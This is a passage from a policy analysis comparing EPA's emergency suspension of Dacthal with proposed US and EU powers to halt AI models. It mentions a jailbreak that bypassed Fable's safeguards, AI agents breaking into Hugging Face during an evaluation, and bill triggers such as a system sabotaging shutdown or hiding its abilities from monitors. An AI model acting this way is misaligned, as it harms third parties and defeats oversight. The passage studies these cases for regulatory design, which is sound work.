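AMVAC apparently neither asked for a hearing nor went to court. Its parent company, American Vanguard, described the emergency order in its report to investors and mentioned neither step. On 19 August AMVAC filed notice that it was giving up all its US registrations for Dacthal, and it later said it would give up those in other countries too.

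AMVAC held out for less than two weeks after EPA announced the order on 6 August. The product was probably not worth defending, since AMVAC had already stopped selling it and the order would have stayed in force during any hearing. AMVAC's parent company, American Vanguard, was also short of money. It lost $25.7 million that quarter and had to renegotiate its bank loans in the week of the announcement.

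EPA took public comments on the request for 30 days. It received three, none of which it thought needed further review, according to its *Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate (DCPA); Final Cancellation Order for Pesticide Registrations* (2024). The cancellation took effect on 23 October, 82 days after Regan signed the emergency order. EPA skipped the usual 180-day wait for growers of minor crops, as the law allows if continued use would cause unreasonable harm.

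AMVAC's surrender also made EPA's 90-day deadline for issuing a notice of intent to cancel irrelevant. Crowell & Moring counted from the order's publication and put the deadline at 5 November. Counting from the signature gives 31 October.

EPA handled leftover stocks much more strictly than it had in the 1980s. It let growers use up ethylene dibromide in 1983 and let some Northwest growers use dinoseb until 1989, but nobody could use Dacthal after the emergency order, and EPA (2024) kept that ban in the final cancellation. Growers could only return what they had, and at first some did not know how. In Ag Alert's *Guidance sought by growers after ban on herbicide*, a grower named Ikeda complained that the agency had basically told them to stop using it. EPA then published answers to common questions, confirming that growers could transport Dacthal back to the retailer or to AMVAC.

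AMVAC paid for most of this. American Vanguard recorded $16.2 million in charges:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds for returned product, worldwide | $12.4 million |
| Write-offs of its own stock | $2.3 million |
| Transport and disposal | $1.5 million |

Under the rules before 1988, AMVAC could have asked the government to pay for at least part of its unsold stock. Farmers and other end users who owned Dacthal on 6 August 2024 can still claim indemnity for their losses, according to EPA, but AMVAC had already reimbursed people who returned it. This is close to what Congress wanted in 1988, but it is only one case, and a manufacturer with a more profitable product might have fought the suspension harder.

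### Why EPA had not used the power for 38 years

The cost of compensation is the easiest explanation to test, because Congress largely removed that cost in October 1988. If it had been the main obstacle, EPA should have used the power more often afterwards, but it issued no emergency order for almost 36 years.

Fear of litigation, which the farmworkers had predicted after the dinoseb ruling, fits the timing better, since the gap began with the dinoseb order and the lawsuits that followed it. The ruling still mattered in the Dacthal order, where EPA cited it several times and analysed the benefits in far more detail than it had for dinoseb. But this does not show that the ruling stopped EPA from suspending other pesticides, and the dinoseb growers' victory was partial and short-lived.

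EPA's pesticide office does lose other lawsuits. Slides by the head of the office (Messina, 2024) list payments for the legal fees of people who successfully sued EPA: about $312,000 in 2022, $1.2 million in 2023 and $916,000 in 2024. The cases he discussed concerned endangered species and tests for chemicals that affect hormones. Such lawsuits take up staff time, but they do not make it riskier to suspend a pesticide.

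A shortage of staff is harder to judge as an explanation. Messina's slides give five staffing levels, all between 543 and 604 full-time posts, and funding of between $152 million and $175 million. The pesticide program's budget in the late 1980s was about $60 million, or roughly $160 million in 2024 prices, so the office has about as much money as it had then. Its workload has probably grown, since it now has to review every pesticide at least every 15 years. A heavier workload could explain why EPA took so long over Dacthal, but not why it issued several emergency orders between 1979 and 1986 and then none for decades.

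Voluntary withdrawal is the explanation for the 38-year gap with the best direct support. A company can ask EPA to cancel a registration at any time, and if it does so early enough, EPA has nothing to suspend. By 2024 this was a normal way to end a registration. The Federal Register page where the Dacthal order ends also contains the start of an EPA notice cancelling some registrations of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, at the manufacturers' request.

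The Dacthal case also suggests that companies give up products more readily when they expect EPA to use its powers. Discussions that began in 2023 led to narrower labels and ended some products. AMVAC stopped selling Dacthal within weeks of the letter that mentioned an emergency suspension, and gave up the product entirely within weeks of the order. If other companies withdrew products for the same reason, the power had some effect even while EPA was not using it. But the threat may have become less convincing because EPA had not carried it out since 1986, and AMVAC kept selling Dacthal until the spring of 2024.

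EPA may also have lacked the evidence to act more often. It issued each of its emergency orders after receiving new and alarming results, such as those from the Alsea study, the tests of groundwater and flour, and the toxicology tests on dinoseb. It cannot base an emergency order on a study that a company has not done, and AMVAC took nine years to deliver the study on Dacthal.

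## Writing a two-tier halt power for AI systems

No US agency has a power over AI systems like the one EPA has over pesticides. But the government stopped two AI models in June 2026 using a law written for exports, and the following month members of Congress proposed powers designed for AI. Anyone drafting such a power faces most of the choices Congress faced in 1972, and the pesticide cases offer some evidence on nearly all of them.

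### The export order of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the AI company Anthropic received a government directive about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and gave no specific details about the national security concern. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique of the order by the think tank R Street Institute, reports that they were off worldwide by midnight.

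Fable was the public version of Mythos, with extra safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government imposed the controls after Amazon said it had found a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic said on 26 June it could release Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations, and that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

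The government did not publish the order at the time. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog identifies two provisions that the department cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. The other allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

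The order stopped the models within seven hours, so a halt can be fast. But Anthropic had to negotiate to bring them back, apparently without any right to a quick hearing, and outsiders could not check the government's reasons. EPA's emergency orders at least set out their evidence at length.

The other well-known halts of 2026 were, by the companies' own accounts, voluntary. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. These pauses have the same weakness as AMVAC's 2024 decision to stop selling Dacthal, since a company can end its own pause whenever it likes.

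### Existing and proposed powers

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request that a provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request safety measures, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Oddly, that condition does not apply to withdrawal, the harsher measure.

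The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, but does not have to. Article 94 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety enforcement. Article 18 normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. The EU therefore also has two tiers, although their rules come from a law about ordinary products.

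In the United States, the fullest proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a "frontier model" (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

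The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also a House bill with sponsors from both parties, would instead let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system once "a covered incident has occurred". These incidents include a system sabotaging an order to shut it down, hiding its abilities from monitors, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in losses.

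| | FIFRA emergency suspension | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent hazard, and no time for a hearing | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Company's say before the halt | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent | None required |
| Company's say afterwards | Hearing on request, with no limit on its length | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | Petition within 48 hours; silence after five days counts as refusal |
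| Who must prove the case | Company | Secretary of Commerce | Not stated |
| How long the halt lasts | Until the hearing ends or, if EPA wins, until cancellation | 45 days at most, then renewable orders of 90 days | No limit stated |
| Court review | District court at once, at a registrant's request | District court in Washington, only after a final order | Appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |

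A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have Congress itself pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. No official would judge any particular model, so the question of whether to hold a hearing before or after the halt would not arise. Companies would later need federal approval to release their most advanced systems, according to AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, which says the bill is unlikely to pass.

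None of these bills is close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the FRONTIER Act is still in a House committee, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) predicted little action before the November elections.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsor's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cites laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of such duties. California's law relies on published safety plans, incident reports and fines, and gives no official the power to halt a model. A state could argue that the bill leaves room for it to create that power. The bill makes its own procedure the only way to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but that rule binds only federal officials.

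### A separate test for acting first

EPA skipped the hearing on Dacthal and on ethylene dibromide in grain, although it had known about both hazards long enough to hold one. FIFRA's separate emergency test did not prevent this. An AI law could prevent it by requiring the agency to state in writing when it first received its evidence and why even a few days' notice would be too long.

The FRONTIER Act satisfies half of that suggestion. The Secretary must give the company notice and a chance to respond unless the imminence of the risk "forecloses" it, in which case the Secretary must explain why in writing. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, that could cover a risk that exists today of a disaster ten years away, because only the risk has to be present or impending. FIFRA avoids this problem because its test is what is likely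 to happen during the proceedings. The test in an AI law could be how much harm the model might do before a hearing could finish.

The Kill Switch Act is triggered by something that has already happened, so the government would not have to make a prediction. That would spare it a dispute like the one over the Alsea study, because showing that a system disobeyed a shutdown order is usually easier than showing that a herbicide caused miscarriages. But the government would have to wait for an incident. Under a similar rule, EPA could not have suspended Dacthal, because no human cases had been reported.

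The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. The research group METR investigated and reported that the agents had been taking a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the break-in was not a covered incident, although the government would have answered that a test which reaches another company's computers is no longer a test. A drafter should settle this by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

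### Fixed clocks

FIFRA does not limit how long a suspension hearing can last. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide.

Thirty days is very short compared with the pesticide cases. Even the aldrin case took 48 days from the start of the hearing to the decision, though the parties could reuse a year's worth of testimony. An AI hearing could be faster because it would not have to follow formal trial rules. The factual questions may also be narrower, such as whether a particular jailbreak works.

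The bill also lets the company gain from delay, whereas a company under a FIFRA emergency order wants to finish quickly. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lapses after 45 days, and the Secretary cannot replace it with a final order while a requested hearing is undecided. A company that requests a hearing on the tenth day and then submits a flood of evidence might prolong the hearing until the order lapses. The Secretary could not issue the same provisional order again without materially different facts. The deadline gives the government a strong reason to be ready, but missing it could put a dangerous model back in use. It would be safer to let a judge extend the order by a week or two when the company has caused the delay.

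The Kill Switch Act has the opposite fault. Its halt orders have no end date, and if the Secretary does not answer a company's petition within five days, the petition is legally denied.

### A deadline for the full case

An emergency halt needs to be followed by a process that reaches a final decision. FIFRA's 90-day rule requires EPA to start a cancellation case but not to finish it, and the temporary ban on 2,4,5-T lasted almost six years.

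AI models have no federal licence to cancel, so the FRONTIER Act relies on renewable orders. Each final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new written finding based on the facts at that time. EPA would have needed about 24 such orders to keep 2,4,5-T off the market until 1985. Each time, it would have had to say whether it still believed the Alsea study, which it had stopped mentioning within ten months. Renewals would take staff time, but they seem a better protection than a single deadline for starting a case that may never be resolved.

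The bill also requires each order to include the conditions for lifting it and to describe a fix if there is one. That would have helped AMVAC, which never found out in a hearing whether EPA's last objection to its safer Dacthal label was sound.

### Scope

EPA could stop one use of ethylene dibromide and allow another to continue because each use had its own instructions on the label. The FRONTIER Act would allow similar distinctions based on customer, purpose, means of access, or whether certain safeguards are in place. The Commerce Department did something like this on 26 June, when it exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reports.

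The June order covered only foreign nationals, yet Anthropic switched the models off for everybody. A partial halt works only if the company can separate one group of users or one function from the rest. The Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and would require the government to consider intermediate steps such as slowing a system down or disabling one ability. These preparations are probably the most useful part of the bill, whether or not anyone ever issues an order under it.

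A drafter should restrict how an AI system may be used rather than list approved customers. EPA let any grower in the region use dinoseb on lentils if they followed the conditions. A list of approved companies invites lobbying and leaves out small firms unknown to the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing in June but objected to "the government picking the customers".

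Substitution matters here too, as it did when EPA banned silvex alongside 2,4,5-T. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a halted model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. It would not stop users from moving to a rival's model, because each order names one developer. If Anthropic was right that other models had similar weaknesses, halting Fable mainly moved the risk to those models. The Secretary could issue several orders at once, just as Canada suspended five grain fumigants together, but would need evidence about each model.

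### Whether customers are heard

Neither AI bill gives customers more of a say than FIFRA gives growers. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer can ask for a hearing, but an order also binds anyone who knows of it and takes part in the activity it stops. That might include a company that hosts the model or builds it into a product, and fines can reach $10 million a day. The Kill Switch Act requires the developer to tell users about an order and how it may affect them, but gives them no way to reply.

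Customers should not be able to delay an emergency order, since there may be thousands of them. But they could submit written evidence of their losses in the first week of the order, and the agency could grant exceptions by type of use while the order is in force. Unlike the dinoseb growers, customers should not have to show that their evidence is new. People at risk from the model should have the same right to submit evidence, since the farmworkers joined the main dinoseb case only on appeal.

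### Courts

The judge in the dinoseb case could only stay EPA's order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could "set aside, limit, suspend, or stay" a final order. "Limit" would presumably let a judge allow some uses and keep others halted, but it is much less clear whether it would let the judge require new safeguards, and lawyers would argue about that in the first case. The statute could let a judge who finds an order too broad narrow it and give the agency a few days to write conditions for the rest, so judges would still not have to design safety measures themselves.

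The bill sends every case to one court in Washington, which would prevent a race to the courthouse like the one over aldrin and conflicting rulings like those on dinoseb in Oregon and Michigan. But except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order, which can last 45 days. Judge Harvey took 43 days from the date of EPA's orders to rule on 2,4,5-T, so in a hard case the bill might delay a ruling only a little. In an easy case, where the government has simply halted the wrong model, 45 days is far too long. The hearing during that period would not be independent either, because the Secretary appoints the hearing officer and makes the decision. A short review by a judge in the first week would fix both problems.

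### Compensation

Neither AI bill provides compensation. Unlike a pesticide ban, a halt leaves no stock to buy back or burn, and the main losses would be a developer's revenue and its customers' interrupted work. It would make sense to pay nothing to a developer whose model was dangerous. Customers could get refunds from the developer, as AMVAC's did. Compensation is harder to decide when an order turns out to have had no good basis, a case FIFRA's indemnity never covered. Paying for those losses would be fair and would make officials more careful, but it might make them too cautious when a catastrophe threatened. If Congress did pay, it should use the Treasury's general fund for claims, as it did for pesticides in 1988, rather than the agency's budget.

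### Staff who can count the benefits

EPA had time to study Dacthal's benefits crop by crop, but an agency that has to act overnight needs the information in advance.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's benefits are weighed against its risks when outside auditors judge a developer's safety measures, but the test for an emergency order mentions only risk. That makes orders quicker and easier to defend. It also means that the Secretary could lawfully halt a model that hospitals rely on without considering what they would do without it. A drafter could require large developers to regularly file a list of their models' main uses and the best substitute for each, such as an older version. EPA had no such list for raspberries when it suspended dinoseb in 1986.

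Someone also has to read the lists. The bill would create an Under Secretary for AI security and let the government license outside organisations to assess developers, which would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would do the work. EPA's pesticide program has well over 500 staff and still took two years to act on the Dacthal study.

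### An example with invented numbers

Suppose outside testers discover that a widely used model can be tricked into breaking into hospital computer networks, and that someone has posted the method on a public forum. A hearing would take 30 days, and the regulator has to decide whether to stop the model before it ends. The figures in this example are invented.

For each option, the regulator compares

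harm averted = chance of a serious attack during the hearing × loss if it happens × share of the risk that the halt removes

with

cost = daily cost to users, after they switch to substitutes × 30 days.

The regulator estimates a 2 percent chance of a serious attack over the 30 days and a loss of $5 billion if one occurs, including a value for lives. Leaving the model alone therefore has an expected cost of $100 million. Stopping the whole model would cost users $8 million a day. Stopping only the functions that let it act on outside networks, while exempting customers whose identity the company has verified, would cost $1 million a day and remove 80 percent of the risk.

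| Until the hearing ends | Expected harm averted | Cost to users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model running | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Stop the risky functions | $80 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Stop the whole model | $100 million | $240 million | –$140 million |

The partial halt is the best choice here, and remains so as long as the chance of an attack is between 0.75 and 21 percent. A full halt beats no halt once the chance passes 4.8 percent. An official who compared only those two options would overlook the partial halt, which is a good reason to make the agency consider scope before it issues an order. If half the attackers would move to another company's model, the partial halt averts only $40 million and is barely worth it.

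The answer is less clear under the five factors Judge Harvey used for 2,4,5-T. An attack on hospitals is clearly serious, and the public forum makes the threat immediate. The benefit of keeping the risky functions on for a month is small. But Harvey also asked whether serious harm was *substantially likely* before a hearing could finish, and a 2 percent chance is not likely in any ordinary sense. The regulator could point to the decision on lead in gasoline that Harvey quoted, which accepted that a smaller chance of a greater harm can count as a danger. A company would reply that Congress chose the word "likely" deliberately.

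If the regulator had put the loss at $500 billion, a chance of only 0.05 percent would be enough, by the same arithmetic, to justify stopping the whole model for a month rather than doing nothing. Without a minimum probability, anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can justify any halt, but too high a minimum would prevent the government from ever acting against the rare catastrophes that the power is for. A drafter could require a credible account of how the harm would happen and who could cause it, and lower the minimum probability as the potential harm grows.

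The last factor is the quality of the information. Suppose one tester put the chance of an attack at 0.5 percent and another at 10 percent. If the low figure is right, the partial halt loses $10 million on average, and if the high figure is right, it saves $370 million on average. Acting before the hearing is sensible despite the poor evidence, as long as the order is narrow and the hearing does follow.

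### Where the comparison weakens

EPA suspends an existing licence, and the company has to justify keeping it. AI developers in the United States need no such licence, and a Trump administration executive order, as The Standard reports, rules out requiring one before release. The FRONTIER Act accordingly puts the burden on the Secretary, who must show that "adequate evidence" supports a halt order. Courts deferred to EPA over 2,4,5-T, but they might defer less to an agency that bears that burden, has no record of earlier safety tests and is applying a new statute. The Sanders and Casar bill would bring AI regulation closer to pesticide regulation by requiring approval before release.

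Pesticide regulators also had doses to work with, and even for Dacthal, EPA could calculate how far workers were above the safe dose. Nobody can do that for a model's ability to help an attacker, because test results change with the instructions, the tools the model can use and the user's skill. In practice, the 2 percent in the example would be somebody's judgment, and a company's experts would give a different figure.

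The largest difference between pesticides and AI systems is time. EPA's quickest emergency order, on ethylene dibromide in 1984, came four days after new data and took effect a month later. A chemical harms people at a fairly steady rate, so a week's delay allows roughly a week's damage, but an AI system might do most of its damage in an afternoon. AI models are also harder to retrieve, because anyone can keep a copy once a developer publishes a model's files, whereas growers had to send back their leftover Dacthal. The Kill Switch Act mostly avoids this problem by covering only companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar, which leaves out models that people run on their own machines.

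An AI halt is easier to justify than a pesticide ban in one respect, because a wrongful halt that ends quickly should do less lasting damage. A company can switch a model back on within a day or so, but a grower who misses the planting season loses the year. The exception is when customers have no backup during the halt.

### Whether to allow a halt before any hearing

The best argument for this tier is that the harm may occur within hours, long before a hearing that takes weeks could finish. The ordinary route would also give a developer a reason to delay, as it did for Velsicol in the chlordane case. Omitting an emergency tier from the law probably wouldn't prevent sudden halts anyway, since in June the government used an export rule to impose one. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had just lost two products to that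 halt, still said government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The FRONTIER Act is meant to hold officials to such a process by making its emergency orders the only lawful way to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still get around this by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army. The Commerce Department's legal citations in June suggested a similar reason.

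Critics of an emergency tier can point to EPA's own use of it. No hearing on any of its emergency suspensions reached a decision, because the companies either withdrew or never requested a hearing, so evidence such as the Alsea study was never fully tested. EPA also used the power to make up for its own delays. An AI agency could do the same, and could threaten an overnight halt to win concessions unrelated to safety. Developers might even run fewer tests if a bad result could lead to an immediate halt.

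These objections are serious, but they apply mostly to an emergency order that lasts for months on evidence nobody else has checked. A no-notice halt on an AI model could work more like the temporary restraining orders to which Judge Harvey compared emergency suspensions. It would expire after ten days unless a judge from outside the agency found that the evidence supported it, and that review would go ahead even if the company had stopped contesting the halt. In the invented example, ten days of the partial halt would cost users $10 million and ten days of the full halt would cost them $80 million, so the government would have to be fairly sure of its case to choose the full halt.
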